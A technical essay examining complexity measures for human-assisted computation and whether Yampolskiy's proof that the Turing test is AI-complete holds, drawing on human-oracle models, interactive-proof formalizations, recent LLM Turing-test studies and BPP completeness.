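*Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation* (Crouser, Hescott and Chang, 2014) developed this approach into the Human Oracle Model and used it to compare several well-known systems that rely on people. *Toward Theoretical Techniques for Measuring the Use of Human Effort* (Crouser, Franklin and colleagues, 2017) then applied the model to software that helps analysts watch computer networks for attacks. The paper surveyed 71 conference papers and found 45 whose main contribution was a system. It sorted most of these into monitoring systems, in which the analyst only confirms or rejects what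 the machine flags, and triage systems, in which the analyst also has to act on it.

Here human and machine work are given as explicit amounts, which are more useful to a designer than big O notation. If a person checks k samples of network traffic and each takes h units of work, the pair of human and machine work is ⟨kh, 0⟩. If a machine first screens every sample, using m units of work on each, and safely discards a fraction s of them, the pair becomes ⟨k(1 − s)h, km⟩. In big O notation, the human's work is O(k) in both cases, even if the machine discards 99% of the samples. Hiding a hundredfold reduction in human work is awkward for a theory meant to measure progress in AI.

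Crouser and colleagues define the complexity of a problem by minimizing human and machine cost over all correct algorithms. Neither of these pairs is smaller in both costs, so there is no minimum until someone decides how much machine work a unit of human work is worth. If both are priced in money, screening saves money whenever m is less than sh. For example, if a human check costs 10 cents and the machine discards 90% of the samples, screening saves money as long as it costs less than 9 cents a sample.

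The triage model adds a second kind of human work. The analyst checks each alert and, if it is real, examines each of the data streams to find the cause. Suppose the machine raises 100 alerts a day, half of them false, and the analyst needs one minute to check an alert and ten minutes to go through the streams. The daily workload is 100 × (1 + 0.5 × 10) = 600 minutes. If 90% of the alerts are false, the workload falls to 200 minutes, but the analyst's time per real attack rises from 12 minutes to 20. The worse system looks better because the formula counts effort and not attacks found.

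One of their formulas is wrong as printed. For a person searching documents without help, it multiplies the effort of judging whether a document is relevant by the effort of judging whether the search is finished. If effort is measured in minutes, the result is in square minutes. The two should be added instead. If the person needs q relevant documents and a fraction P of the collection is relevant, they will read about q/P documents and decide q times whether they have enough.

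### What goes on inside a human step

Manuel Blum, who worked on the CAPTCHA paper, later helped develop a model of the steps people take when they compute in their heads. In *The Complexity of Human Computation*, Blum and Vempala (2017) wanted methods for mentally turning a website's name into a password, so that an eavesdropper with a powerful computer who sees a few passwords still can't predict the next.

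The model treats a person as a kind of Turing machine with two memories. Long-term memory is huge, slow to write to and fairly quick to read, while short-term memory holds only two or three items. One measure, PREP, covers the work of learning the method and memorizing a secret key. The other, PROC, counts the reads and writes needed to process one input. Moving to the next letter takes one step, and so does looking up a memorized digit for that letter. Adding digits takes one step for each digit produced, so 4 + 3 takes one step, but adding 4 and 9 and keeping the last digit takes two, because the person produces 13 and then 3. If a method replaces each letter with a digit and keeps the last digit of a running total, a six-letter name takes about 20 steps.

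Even at this level, one has to choose what counts as a step. *Usability of Humanly Computable Passwords* (2017) describes a version of the model that counts only writes to working memory.

Blum and Vempala insist on exact counts because big O notation is misleading for inputs small enough to handle mentally. The exponential function 10^(x/10) eventually outgrows the linear function 10(x + 10), but it is smaller for every x from 0 to 25, which may be the whole range that matters for a person. Similarly, the easiest way for a person to show that 91 isn't prime is to try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, even though trial division takes exponential time on large numbers and polynomial-time tests exist.

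Blum and Vempala also point out that a person may be able to compute f and g separately but not f(g(x)), because the output of g doesn't fit in short-term memory. This matters for a theory of completeness because Karp's list depended on reductions that chain together, and procedures that people carry out in their heads may not chain. A human-assisted machine avoids this problem by storing the output of g and showing it to the person again, which requires a second question.

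### When the human can be wrong

If the human answers correctly only with probability p, asking again can help only if the human gives a new answer instead of repeating the first. *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation* (Jie Wang, 2026) studies this for programs that consult an AI model, but the mathematics is the same for a fallible person. The paper distinguishes a "cached" oracle, which gives the same answer every time it gets the same question, from a "fresh" oracle, which draws an independent answer each time.

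If yes and no are equally likely to be right and only one question is relevant, no strategy with a cached oracle can be right more often than (1 + d)/2. The total variation distance, d, measures how differently the oracle behaves in the two cases, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). For example, if a person says yes 80% of the time when the right answer is yes and 20% of the time when it is no, then d is 0.6 and the limit is 80%.

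With a fresh oracle, Wang shows that the error falls exponentially as the number of answers grows. For a person who is right 80% of the time, a majority vote performs as follows:

| Independent answers | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 11 | 1.2% |
| 21 | 0.1% |

In the threshold example, one wrong answer puts the boundary in the wrong place. With a single 80%-reliable answer to each of the 20 questions, the machine finds the exact boundary only about 1% of the time. With 21 independent answers to each question, it succeeds about 98% of the time. That takes 420 answers, still far fewer than a million.

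Tamsyn Waterhouse of Google proposed valuing a human answer by how much uncertainty it removes. By that measure, an 80%-reliable answer to an evenly balanced question is worth about 0.28 bits, against 1 bit for a perfect one. Locating the boundary takes about 20 bits, so even the best method would need around 70 answers. Repeating every question 21 times is simple but uses far more answers than necessary.

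Majority voting works only if each answer is more likely right than wrong. If the chance of a right answer is below 50%, asking more often makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If we know that somebody is wrong 80% of the time, we can reverse their answers, but to find that out we need some questions whose answers we already know.

It helps much more if the machine can check the answers, as it can with a finished Sudoku. Wang shows that the machine then needs 1/p attempts on average, even when p is far below one half. Someone who is right one time in ten is then quite useful, since 29 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including a correct solution.

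### People as oracles

All this depends on independent answers, which people rarely give. Someone who sees the same question twice may remember their first answer and repeat it. Asking different people is better, but they often make the same mistakes. Suppose everybody gets the same 10% of the questions wrong, perhaps because of an optical illusion, and each person is independently right eight times in nine on the rest. Each person is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority vote can't be right on more than 90% of the questions, however many people take part. With 20 questions to get right, the chance of finding the exact boundary is then at most about 12%.

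Waterhouse's approach suggests that we could account for correlated errors by measuring how much a second answer adds once we have the first. Wang leaves open how to handle correlated errors and oracles whose behaviour changes over time. Independence is still a common assumption. For example, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) includes it in the definition of an oracle, even for repeats of the same question.

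A single probability p for a whole problem is also unrealistic, because some inputs are harder than others. In the experiments reported in *Computational cognitive requirements of random decision problems*, people did worse on the instances of knapsack-packing, route-planning and logical satisfiability puzzles that are harder for computers. Binary search converges on the items closest to the threshold, which are probably the hardest for people to label. If accuracy there drops to 55%, getting the error down to 1% takes more than 500 independent answers per question, instead of about 13.

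Fatigue is a separate problem. Crouser and colleagues assume that every answer takes the same effort, an assumption they call naive. People slow down and make more mistakes during long, dull tasks, and eventually they refuse to go on. If each answer takes a small, fixed amount of time longer than the one before, the total time grows with the square of the number of answers. This would hardly affect a method that needs twenty answers, but the human-only method would take much longer than O(n) suggests.

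A person may also need to ask a question before answering. An oracle can model this if its replies can include requests such as "show me the previous hour of traffic". The machine can then send a new query with the extra data attached, much as it resends the conversation in the Turing test. Wang's oracle can also give answers that depend on everything said so far. Crouser, Ottley and Chang argue that an oracle model can't capture a person's questions because an oracle has to answer from the input alone. Their argument holds for an oracle limited to yes and no. The machine also has to understand what the person wants, which is harder. If people can ask anything in ordinary language, the machine may need the ability that the human was there to supply.

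### What the costs leave undefined

The pair of complexities measures how a method divides its work between a person and a machine, not how hard the person's part is. In the ESP game, two players who can't communicate see the same picture and try to type the same word. Its complexity is ⟨O(n), O(n)⟩, the same as that of the Turing test with a human who remembers the conversation, because naming a picture and replying convincingly to a suspicious judge each count as one answer. Two problems can therefore have the same complexity even if a solver for one doesn't help with the other.

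The listed amounts of human work are also only upper limits, because each comes from a known method. For the threshold, we could prove that 20 answers are necessary, since the human was the only source of information about w. We have no similar proof for conversation or vision. If a computer could simulate a human brain efficiently, the minimum human work for anything a brain can do would be zero, and every entry in the table would reflect only the programming methods known in 2007. Reading distorted text, for example, takes far less human help now than it did then.

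Human-assisted machines are still a reasonable way to compare designs when human help is expensive and the task is fixed. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses a similar measure. It treats human judgment as an oracle and looks for ways two AI systems can debate a question using few human answers.

A theory of completeness also needs a definite class of problems, and "whatever the human oracle can solve" isn't one until someone specifies the human. A chess grandmaster, a Finnish translator and a four-year-old can solve different problems, and competent adults disagree about the right answers to many questions of meaning or taste. Yampolskiy later proposed two candidates: HumanBest, which combines the abilities of every human mind, and HumanAverage, which gives the average human answer.

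## Does the proof that the Turing test is AI-complete go through?

HumanBest and HumanAverage are part of Yampolskiy's attempt to model a theory of AI problems on Cook and Karp's work on NP, with a class of problems, a first complete problem, and reductions from that problem to others. The 2012 paper uses the Turing test as the first complete problem, as does *Turing Test as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness* (Yampolskiy, 2013).

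### The definitions and the proof

Each oracle takes one string of text and returns another. The input can encode anything, even a film, and a computer may convert it into a form that a person can watch or read. The computer must not help in any other way, or the oracle would have a computer's abilities as well as a human's.

An AI problem is any problem that the human oracle can solve. The other definitions are modeled on those for NP:

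- A problem is **AI-complete** if it is an AI problem and a polynomial-time algorithm can convert every AI problem into it.
- A problem is **AI-hard** if some AI-complete problem has a polynomial-time Turing reduction to it. People may be unable to solve it.
- A problem is **AI-easy** if a polynomial-time program could solve it by querying an oracle for some AI problem.

The name "AI-easy" is misleading. Every AI problem reduces to itself, so even the AI-complete ones are AI-easy. Testing whether a 300-digit number is prime is also AI-easy, although no unaided person could do it, because the program can run the test without using the oracle.

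The proof that the Turing test is AI-complete has two steps, membership and hardness. Yampolskiy regards membership as trivial because the test requires human-like performance, which human oracles produce by definition. The hardness step covers any problem that the oracle can solve. Each case of such a problem consists of an input string and an output string. A judge can use the input as a question in a Turing test and the output as the expected answer, so a machine that passes the test can solve the problem.

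### Plausible answers and correct ones

The hardness step treats the Turing test as a problem in which each input has a correct answer, but a test doesn't automatically come with correct answers. The natural choice is to use the conversation so far as the input and the witness's next reply as the answer. Many replies would be acceptable, though, so we still have to decide which ones count as correct.

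If the correct reply is whatever the human oracle would say, the proof works, but it shows only that imitating the oracle is at least as hard as any problem the oracle can solve, which is true by definition. If a correct reply is one that keeps the judge from identifying the machine, as in Turing's game, the proof fails, because a convincing reply can be wrong. In Turing's 1950 paper, the judge asks the witness to add 34,957 and 70,764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds and says 105,621. The right answer is 105,721, but the mistake makes the witness seem more human.

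The same thing happens with problems that only a few people can solve. A stranger asked to translate a Finnish poem will most likely reply that they don't know Finnish. A machine can pass the Turing test by giving the same reply, but anyone using it as a translator would get that reply for every poem.

So the reduction depends on whom the judge compares the machine with:

| Comparison | Problems in the class | Does the reduction work? |
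|---|---|---|
| An ordinary person | Those HumanBest can solve | No, because "I don't know" is convincing |
| An ordinary person | Those an ordinary person can solve | Not quite, because ordinary mistakes and refusals are convincing too |
| HumanBest | Those HumanBest can solve | Yes, but every real person would fail the test |

The last row saves the theorem by replacing the Turing test with an examination in everything that anyone knows.

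### What the two oracles would answer

HumanBest also needs a rule for choosing among people who disagree. Yampolskiy's sketch of the function uses what look like "or" signs to stand for the minds. Read literally, these signs would make the oracle say yes whenever anybody said yes. On a more generous reading, it gives the right answer whenever anybody has it, but then lucky guesses would count, and HumanBest could "solve" questions that nobody understands. If eight billion people each answered 30 yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, the chance that at least one of them got all 30 right would be over 99.9%.

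To exclude luck, we could choose one person for each problem in advance, such as whoever is most reliable at it. That works for arithmetic and Finnish, but not for judging whether a joke is funny or a remark was rude, because we can't say who is most reliable until we have decided whose answer counts as right.

HumanAverage avoids this for yes-or-no questions, where it can return the majority answer. Free text is harder, since there is no average reply to "What's your name?" Taking the most common reply to each question separately could produce a witness whose name, home town and job don't fit together. For numerical estimates, the average may be too accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel and bring it closer to the truth than most people's estimates. Yampolskiy allows other ways of combining answers, but each one defines a different oracle and so possibly a different class.

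### One question or many

The definition of AI-complete requires converting one problem into another, which seems to mean a many-one reduction. The proof is introduced as a Turing reduction, but it is in fact a many-one reduction because it uses one question and takes the reply as the answer. The definition of AI-hard requires only a Turing reduction.

This inconsistency matters less than it would for NP, because a person who can reliably answer a yes-or-no question can also answer its opposite, so it makes little difference that a Turing reduction can reverse an answer and a many-one reduction can't. But a Turing reduction also lets a program do much of its own work between questions. The primality test became AI-easy this way, so a problem can reduce to an AI problem without being one. A consistent theory would use many-one reductions for completeness wherever possible, with any use of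 the weaker Turing reductions stated explicitly.

### The best defence of the theorem

One could defend the theorem by pointing out that complexity theory has complete problems that look just as empty. One is the problem of deciding, given a checking program, an input and a time limit, whether the program would accept some proof for that input within the limit. If the limit is written as a row of strokes, so that a longer limit makes a longer input, this problem is NP-complete almost by definition. To reduce any problem in NP to it, we attach that problem's checking program to the input, and this is accepted as a legitimate reduction.

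The question "What would the human oracle answer to this?" could play the same role for AI problems. The reduction needs a small repair, because an oracle given only the string "91" can't tell whether we are asking if 91 is prime or if it is a multiple of seven. Adding a fixed description of the problem to every input fixes this. The repaired theorem is true, given a definite oracle and a judge who demands that oracle's answers.

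But the generic problem was the easy part of the theory of NP. Cook's achievement was to reduce it to satisfiability, a problem whose definition doesn't mention programs. He did this by describing a program's steps in a formula. Yampolskiy has no comparable description of how a person gets from a question to an answer. An equivalent of Cook's theorem would have to reduce the human oracle to a problem that we can state without mentioning people.

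### Question answering, speech, chess and programming

Yampolskiy's next complete problem is question answering. It is an AI problem because people can answer questions. It is AI-hard because a program could pass the Turing test by turning each of the judge's remarks into a question for a question-answering oracle and sending back the answer. The program can ask the oracle what an ordinary person would say, since answers that were always correct would soon show more knowledge than a person has.

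Question answering would make a better first complete problem than the Turing test. Its solver has to return correct answers, so any AI problem that we can put into words reduces to it directly, without the difficulty that plausible mistakes create for the Turing test. We would still have to define the oracle whose answers count as correct.

Yampolskiy adds that the questions must be able to refer back to earlier ones, since machines such as IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* against human champions, could already handle questions that stand alone. This requirement adds no real restriction, because a single question can include the whole conversation so far and ask what comes next. Yampolskiy suggests attaching the transcript in this way in the argument about programming. *Jeopardy!* was easier because of the kind of questions used on the show.

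Yampolskiy uses Shahaf and Amir's text-to-speech method to reduce question answering to speech understanding. The reduction works only if "understanding" speech includes answering spoken questions. A program that only transcribes speech, even perfectly, would return the original written question without an answer. If understanding does include answering, speech understanding is just question answering with spoken input.

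Yampolskiy gives chess as an example of a problem that isn't AI-complete, because a standard board can hold only limited information. There are roughly 10⁴⁵ legal positions, so one position can encode about 150 bits, or some 30 words of English at Claude Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter. That rules out converting a long question directly into a single chess position, but not a Turing reduction, which could use many positions.

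A better argument is that standard chess has finitely many positions, so in principle a program could store the best move for each one. A chess oracle therefore gives a polynomial-time program no power that it couldn't have without it. If every AI problem reduced to chess, polynomial-time programs could solve every AI problem. So chess isn't AI-complete unless that is true. (The same argument applies to any problem with finitely many inputs, which is awkward for a theory about creatures who can read only so much.)

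Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that every problem solvable in exponential time reduces to chess generalized to boards of any size. If a computer could simulate human thought in exponential time, this generalized chess would therefore be AI-hard, and a perfect player could hold a conversation through chess positions. To write that reduction, we would first need a program that simulates a person, but the definition requires only that a reduction exists, even if nobody knows how to construct it.

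Programming, the last example, means turning a description in ordinary language into working code that meets even the unstated requirements, such as responding within a minute. Yampolskiy reduces the Turing test to programming by asking for a program that replies to the judge's remark as an average human would. This isn't a many-one reduction, because we still have to run the code to get the reply, but it is enough for AI-hardness. The reduction relies on the average human, so it can't carry over a completeness result that holds only for HumanBest.

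The argument that programming isn't AI-complete is weaker. It rests on the claim that people can't solve every case, and its example is a request to write a program that passes the Turing test. Nobody knew how to do that in 2012, but that didn't make it impossible, and people have since written such programs. A request for a program that solves the halting problem would have been a safer example, since no such program can exist, but even that works only if impossible requests count as cases of the problem.

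### A class defined by what it requires

Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz had earlier proposed a different classification, also with human oracles, in *A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems* (2010). They take artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean human-level intelligence. In Yampolskiy's summary, problems that require human-level intelligence are AGI-bound, problems at least as hard as every AGI-bound problem are AGI-hard, and the rest are of no interest to AGI researchers.

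The important difference between the two theories is which problems they put in the basic class. Yampolskiy includes every problem that human intelligence is sufficient to solve, even adding two and two. Demasi and colleagues include only problems that require human intelligence, which is closer to what people mean by AI-complete. But to show that a problem belongs in their class, one has to prove that nothing less than human-level intelligence could solve it. Special-purpose programs beat the world chess champion, although people had thought that excellent chess required something like general intelligence. Lower bounds in complexity theory are so difficult because they require proving that a task can't be done by simpler means, and here such a proof would be needed just to find out whether a problem is in the class.

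### Mathematical models of the test

Yampolskiy notes that others had already expressed the Turing test as an interactive proof, in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering unpredictable questions. Researchers have used these models and later ones to examine what it would take to pass the test, which bears on whether passing proves as much as the reduction requires.

Bradford and Wollowski (1994), in *A Formalization of the Turing Test*, used two theorems about interactive proofs. One prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Two such provers who can't confer can do the same for any problem in NEXPTIME, a class at least as large as PSPACE. A problem is in NEXPTIME if every yes answer has a proof that a program can check in exponential time. Bradford and Wollowski modeled the machine as able to solve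 only problems in P and gave the human unlimited computing power. The questioner and the human then act as two provers, while the questioner and the machine can do only what one prover could. The test can therefore tell human from machine if PSPACE and NEXPTIME differ, which was an open question when they wrote.

They also derived a result in the other direction. If the test is good enough to separate people from machines, and two unlimited provers can do anything that people can do in conversation, then PSPACE and NEXPTIME are different. It would be strange if running Turing tests could settle a question in pure mathematics, and this implication comes from the assumptions. Real people can't work out who wins at Reversi on an enormous board. Computers do better on problems like that, so a sensible judge would decide that the witness who gave up is the human.

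Chutchev (2010), also titled *A Formalization of the Turing Test*, makes no such assumption about human power. A program that can reproduce the human's behaviour passes. If the human can do something that no program can, there is a way to run the test that exposes every machine, even if the judge asks only blank questions, provided the human follows an agreed strategy. Whether any machine can pass therefore depends on whether human behaviour is computable, which the model leaves open.

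Another of Chutchev's results counts more strongly against the claim that passing proves ability. When both the judge and the human follow fixed programs, some machine can pass while ignoring the questions. It simulates a test in which the human's program plays both the human and the machine, and it gives the replies that the program gives in that simulation. A machine of this kind that answers every question always exists, but no general procedure can construct one from descriptions of the judge and the human. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) also proves that even a judge able to solve the halting problem can't distinguish a human from a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory, because any finite conversation could have come from a large enough automaton.

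Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, shows how to rule out a machine that passes the test by looking up stored replies. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined such a machine, with a table that holds a sensible reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber generously estimates that the universe can store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. At one bit per character, a table that covered every conversation of about 670 characters, or 140 words, would fill it. People say that much in under a minute, so a machine that can handle any conversation longer than this must do more than look up replies.

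Shieber treats the test as a random sample to show that the machine can handle conversations it hasn't yet had. If a machine could respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible prompts, its chance of responding sensibly to at least 75% of k randomly chosen prompts would be less than e^(−k/16). For 100 prompts, that is about 1 in 500. For 300, Shieber gives 1 in 10¹⁰, but the formula gives about 1 in 140 million. The error is harmless because a tighter standard bound, e^(−k/8), puts the chance well below 1 in 10¹⁰.

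This is a good answer to Block, but it doesn't repair Yampolskiy's reduction, which requires correct answers to every case of a particular problem. Shieber's machine only has to give sensible replies to most prompts. Questions about Finnish poetry are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so a machine could fail every one without noticeably lowering its score.

### Machines that have passed

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party version, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each conversation lasted up to five minutes, and the judge then chose which witness was human. Across 1,023 games, judges chose the machine this often:

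| Machine | Share of games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The ELIZA result shows that the judges weren't just guessing. The persona was a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, used some slang and usually replied in fewer than five words. The prompt also told the model that it didn't have wide knowledge of the world and shouldn't pretend to.

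The persona shows the gap between plausible and correct answers in practice. It doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing the underlying model, partly by telling the model to appear less knowledgeable. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, while 61% involved small talk. Judges who cited a witness's lack of knowledge as their reason for thinking it was human were among the most likely to be right.

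*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed a Turing test in Finland, in a text-only experiment that 36 participants completed in May 2026. Judges put each question to both a person and a model, and chose again which was the person after each pair of answers.

If Yampolskiy's theorem applied to this kind of test, GPT-4.5 could have solved every problem that people can solve, after a quick conversion. Two months later, the results of *Open CaptchaWorld* on interactive puzzles showed that it couldn't. A defender of the theorem could fairly reply that five minutes with an untrained judge isn't enough. Jones and Bergen suggest longer conversations, expert judges and rewards for guessing correctly. Those changes would make the test harder to pass, but "I don't know" would still be a convincing reply whenever most people wouldn't know.

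The 73% figure also shows that GPT-4.5 wasn't computing anything like the HumanAverage function. A perfect imitation of the human witnesses would win half its games. GPT-4.5 won more because it differed from them in ways that made it seem more human to judges. The people playing against it convinced the judge only 27% of the time, so even the "trivial" membership step, which says that humans can pass the test, depends on the opponent.

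Yampolskiy also lists judging the Turing test as a likely AI-complete problem. This problem is well defined, since each pair of conversations has one right answer. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) uses 557 pairs from a three-party experiment by Jones and Bergen as a fixed test for AI judges. But an AI-complete problem must be one that the human oracle can solve, and typical judges in that experiment did worse than chance against GPT-4.5 with its persona. If HumanAverage stands for people like them, judging that model isn't an AI problem, so it can't be AI-complete.

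Suppose instead that a machine passed the stronger test by matching HumanBest's answer to every question in polynomial time. Every AI problem would then be solvable in polynomial time, and a Turing reduction from any AI problem to any other could run the machine without consulting the solver for the other problem. Noughts and crosses would be AI-complete, like conversation, just as every problem in NP would be complete under such reductions if P equaled NP. Nobody has to build the machine for this to follow, because the definitions require only that a suitable algorithm exists. If human thought can be simulated in polynomial time, as many AI researchers assume, Yampolskiy's classes already fail to separate hard problems from easy ones.

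## Do these reductions capture what people mean by AI-complete?

### A person can read only so much

Yampolskiy's classes have a problem even if no computer can simulate a human mind. Someone who read 250 words a minute, 16 hours a day, for 80 years would get through about 7 billion words. Nobody could finish a longer question, so people can answer only finitely many questions. As with standard chess, a program could in principle store all the answers, and some fixed, though astronomical, number of steps would always be enough. Every AI problem is then solvable in polynomial time, so being able to convert one into another in polynomial time doesn't show anything about how the two are related.

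Such a program feels like cheating. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) traces this feeling to the fact that all the real computation went into writing the table, so the program only has to find the right entry. But the paper also points out that ordinary computation uses tables. A child who multiplies 771 by 81 recalls 7 × 8 and then follows a procedure. With a table of about 100 entries, the school method can multiply two 20-digit numbers using 400 single-digit products and some addition, whereas a table covering every pair of 20-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰ entries.

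One repair is to imagine an idealized person who never dies or gets bored, has unlimited paper, and gets more time for longer questions. The set of questions is then infinite, and polynomial time is a meaningful limit again. But the class now depends on how much time we allow, because this person can carry out any computer program by hand. With exponential time, they could work out who wins at chess on boards of any size. Generalized chess would then be an AI problem, and probably an AI-complete one, since every problem solvable in exponential time reduces to it, but hardly anyone uses the term that way. If we allow only polynomial time, the class goes beyond P only when people can do something that efficient programs can't.

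It's also unclear what an idealized person would say. We can ask people whether a short joke is funny, but there may be no fact about how they would react to one that takes a thousand years to tell.

The other repair is to state actual numbers, as the (δ, τ) definition of a hard problem does. Each reduction would then have explicit limits, such as five questions to the solver and a million steps. If we also limit the program's length, to a terabyte for instance, the giant table no longer fits. The drawback is that these numbers grow when we chain reductions. If ten reductions in a row each ask five questions for every question they receive, the last solver has to answer 5¹⁰ questions, or nearly ten million. This growth doesn't show up when we only require polynomial time, because any fixed number of polynomial-time reductions in a row still takes polynomial time.

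Even with numerical limits, a program can exist without anybody having it. Cryptographers met this problem with hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so some two files must share one. Rogaway (2006), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, observes that a simple program that prints such a pair therefore always exists, but people may be unable to write it down. Rogaway's remedy is to state each theorem as an explicit reduction, which turns any successful attack on a larger system into such a pair. A theorem about AI could likewise give a procedure that turns any solver for speech understanding into a solver for question answering. This theorem would be informative even though a table of answers exists in principle, because nobody has the table.

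### Completeness that comes free

Suppose we have repaired the time limits and chosen a human oracle H. The natural class to study contains every problem that a polynomial-time program can solve by questioning H, which is close to what Yampolskiy calls AI-easy. A complete problem for this class is easy to find: "answer as H would". It is in the class because a program can pass the question to H and return the reply. Every other problem in the class reduces to it because the polynomial-time program that solves that problem by questioning H is a Turing reduction.

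The proof works for any oracle. H could be a chess grandmaster, a phone book or an imagined solver for the halting problem, so the theorem contains no information about people or intelligence. In *AI-completeness*, posted to a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Shipman (2007) called Turing's imitation game "practically the definition of AI-complete". Shipman meant this as a recommendation, but it also describes the difficulty, which is that the game is AI-complete almost by definition.

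Many-one reductions are more demanding. Suppose H can only say whether a photograph is funny. A program can determine whether an album contains an odd number of funny photographs by querying H about each one and counting, so this problem is in the class. But there may be no way to turn an album into a single photograph that is funny exactly when the number is odd. "Is this photograph funny?" is therefore complete under Turing reductions, but probably not under many-one reductions. Many-one reductions still have a trivial complete problem for every H: "Would this program output yes on this input within this many steps if H answered its queries?"

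A useful result would start from a problem defined without mentioning H. Shipman suggested two games with exact rules. In one, each player designs a program of a given size that runs as long as possible before stopping, and must prove that it stops. In the other, players set each other equations to solve. Both seem to require great mathematical ability, but neither comes with a reduction from other problems. For example, nobody has a procedure that turns "is this remark rude?" into an equation whose solution gives the answer.

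We can get closer to a useful result by asking whether producing an answer reduces to comparing answers. Suppose a solver can pick the more promising of two unfinished replies. A program can use it to write a reply one character at a time, much as it could fill in a Sudoku grid using a yes-or-no solver. With 26 letters, a space and a mark that ends the reply, choosing each character takes 27 comparisons, so a reply of 100 characters takes about 2,700.

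Now suppose the solver can compare only finished replies. The program must generate the candidates itself, and there are more than 10¹⁴³ strings of that length. It could start with a bad reply and keep every small change that the solver prefers, but it might get stuck on a mediocre reply that no small change improves. We can't tell from the definitions whether a cleverer procedure could produce good translations using a solver that only judges them. A theory of AI-completeness should let us answer such questions.

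### When the human makes mistakes

The free theorem requires an oracle with definite answers. If the human errs with some probability, the class may have no complete problem. Complexity theorists met this difficulty with BPP, the class of decision problems that a randomized program can solve in polynomial time with bounded error. The program must output yes with probability at least 2/3 when the right answer is yes, and at most 1/3 when it is no. Because of this gap, a majority vote over many runs can make errors as rare as one likes.

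Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, considers the obvious candidate for a BPP-complete problem, which is to decide whether a given coin-tossing program outputs yes on a given input with probability at least 2/3 within a given time limit. Every problem in BPP reduces to this one, but nobody has shown that it belongs to BPP. The candidate has to cover programs that output yes with probability between 1/3 and 2/3, which the definition of BPP excludes. If a program outputs yes with probability 2/3 minus 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the right answer is no, but detecting the shortfall would take roughly 2²⁰⁰ runs.

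We would like to allow only programs that respect the gap. *Small Bounded-Error Computations and Completeness* explains why this is difficult. Theorists construct complete problems for classes like NP by listing all programs with a given resource limit, but no general procedure can tell which programs respect the gap on every input. According to Beyersdorff and Sadowski (2010), in *Do There Exist Complete Sets for Promise Classes?*, the existence of a complete problem is closely tied to whether there is another way to list suitable programs that cover the whole class. They left that question open but showed that many such classes have hard problems if programs also receive a little "advice", a hint that depends only on the length of the input.

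Sipser's *On relativization and the existence of complete sets* (1982) constructs an oracle for which BPP has no complete problem when every program can consult it. Theorists usually build such oracles in stages, each of which rules out one pairing of a candidate problem with a possible reduction. At each stage, they choose some of the oracle's answers so that either the candidate's program accepts some input with a probability between BPP's two thresholds, which disqualifies it from BPP, or the reduction gives a wrong answer.

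Sipser's 1982 result rules out any proof of completeness for BPP that would work for every oracle, but it doesn't show that BPP itself lacks a complete problem. Katz reports the current conjecture that BPP equals P, in which case nearly every problem in BPP is complete. Oracle results can also mislead about what holds without an oracle. Fortnow's *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* describes a surprising example. Fortnow and Sipser built an oracle for which interactive proofs don't cover all of coNP, but other theorists later proved that without an oracle they cover all of PSPACE.

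A theory of human-assisted computation can't set the oracle aside in this way, because the human is part of the model. The probability that a randomly chosen person answers yes also often falls in the gap between 1/3 and 2/3. For example, if 60% of people consider a remark rude, a program that asks a random person and repeats the answer outputs yes with probability 0.6. "Answer as a person would" is therefore not a bounded-error problem, so the membership step of the free theorem fails.

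The difficulty goes away if every question has a right answer and the human gives it with the same known probability on every question, say 80%, making fresh errors each time. The problem "give the right answer" is then in the class. It is also complete if reductions can toss coins and have no help except the solver, because a reduction can imitate the human by reversing each of the solver's answers with probability 20%. Shahaf and Amir's probabilistic human, who has a fixed success rate for each problem, comes close to this, but real people don't, because they find some questions much harder than others.

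A more realistic repair is to use promise problems, in which a solver has to be right only on certain inputs and can answer anything on the rest. Katz shows that the promise version of BPP does have a complete problem, which is the obvious candidate restricted to programs that accept with probability at least 2/3 or reject with probability at least 2/3. If we likewise count only the questions on which at least two-thirds of people agree, then "What would most people say?" is complete for the corresponding class.

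But this theory doesn't cover contested questions, and we can't always tell which those are. We would have to poll about 560 people to distinguish two-thirds agreement from 60% with a 5% chance of error either way, and about 54,000 to distinguish it from 66%. Reductions also become harder to construct, because they mustn't turn a clear question into a contested one, to which the solver could give any answer.

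### Solvers and the methods that build them

Researchers who called vision or translation AI-complete may have been thinking more about what it would take to build a solver than about what the solver could do. *AI-completeness* (Chow, 2007), the post that Shipman was answering, called a problem AI-complete if the methods that produce a solver for it could also produce a solver for any problem that requires intelligence. Chow noted that this differs slightly from a reduction. The first solver need not help with the second problem, as long as the methods carry over.

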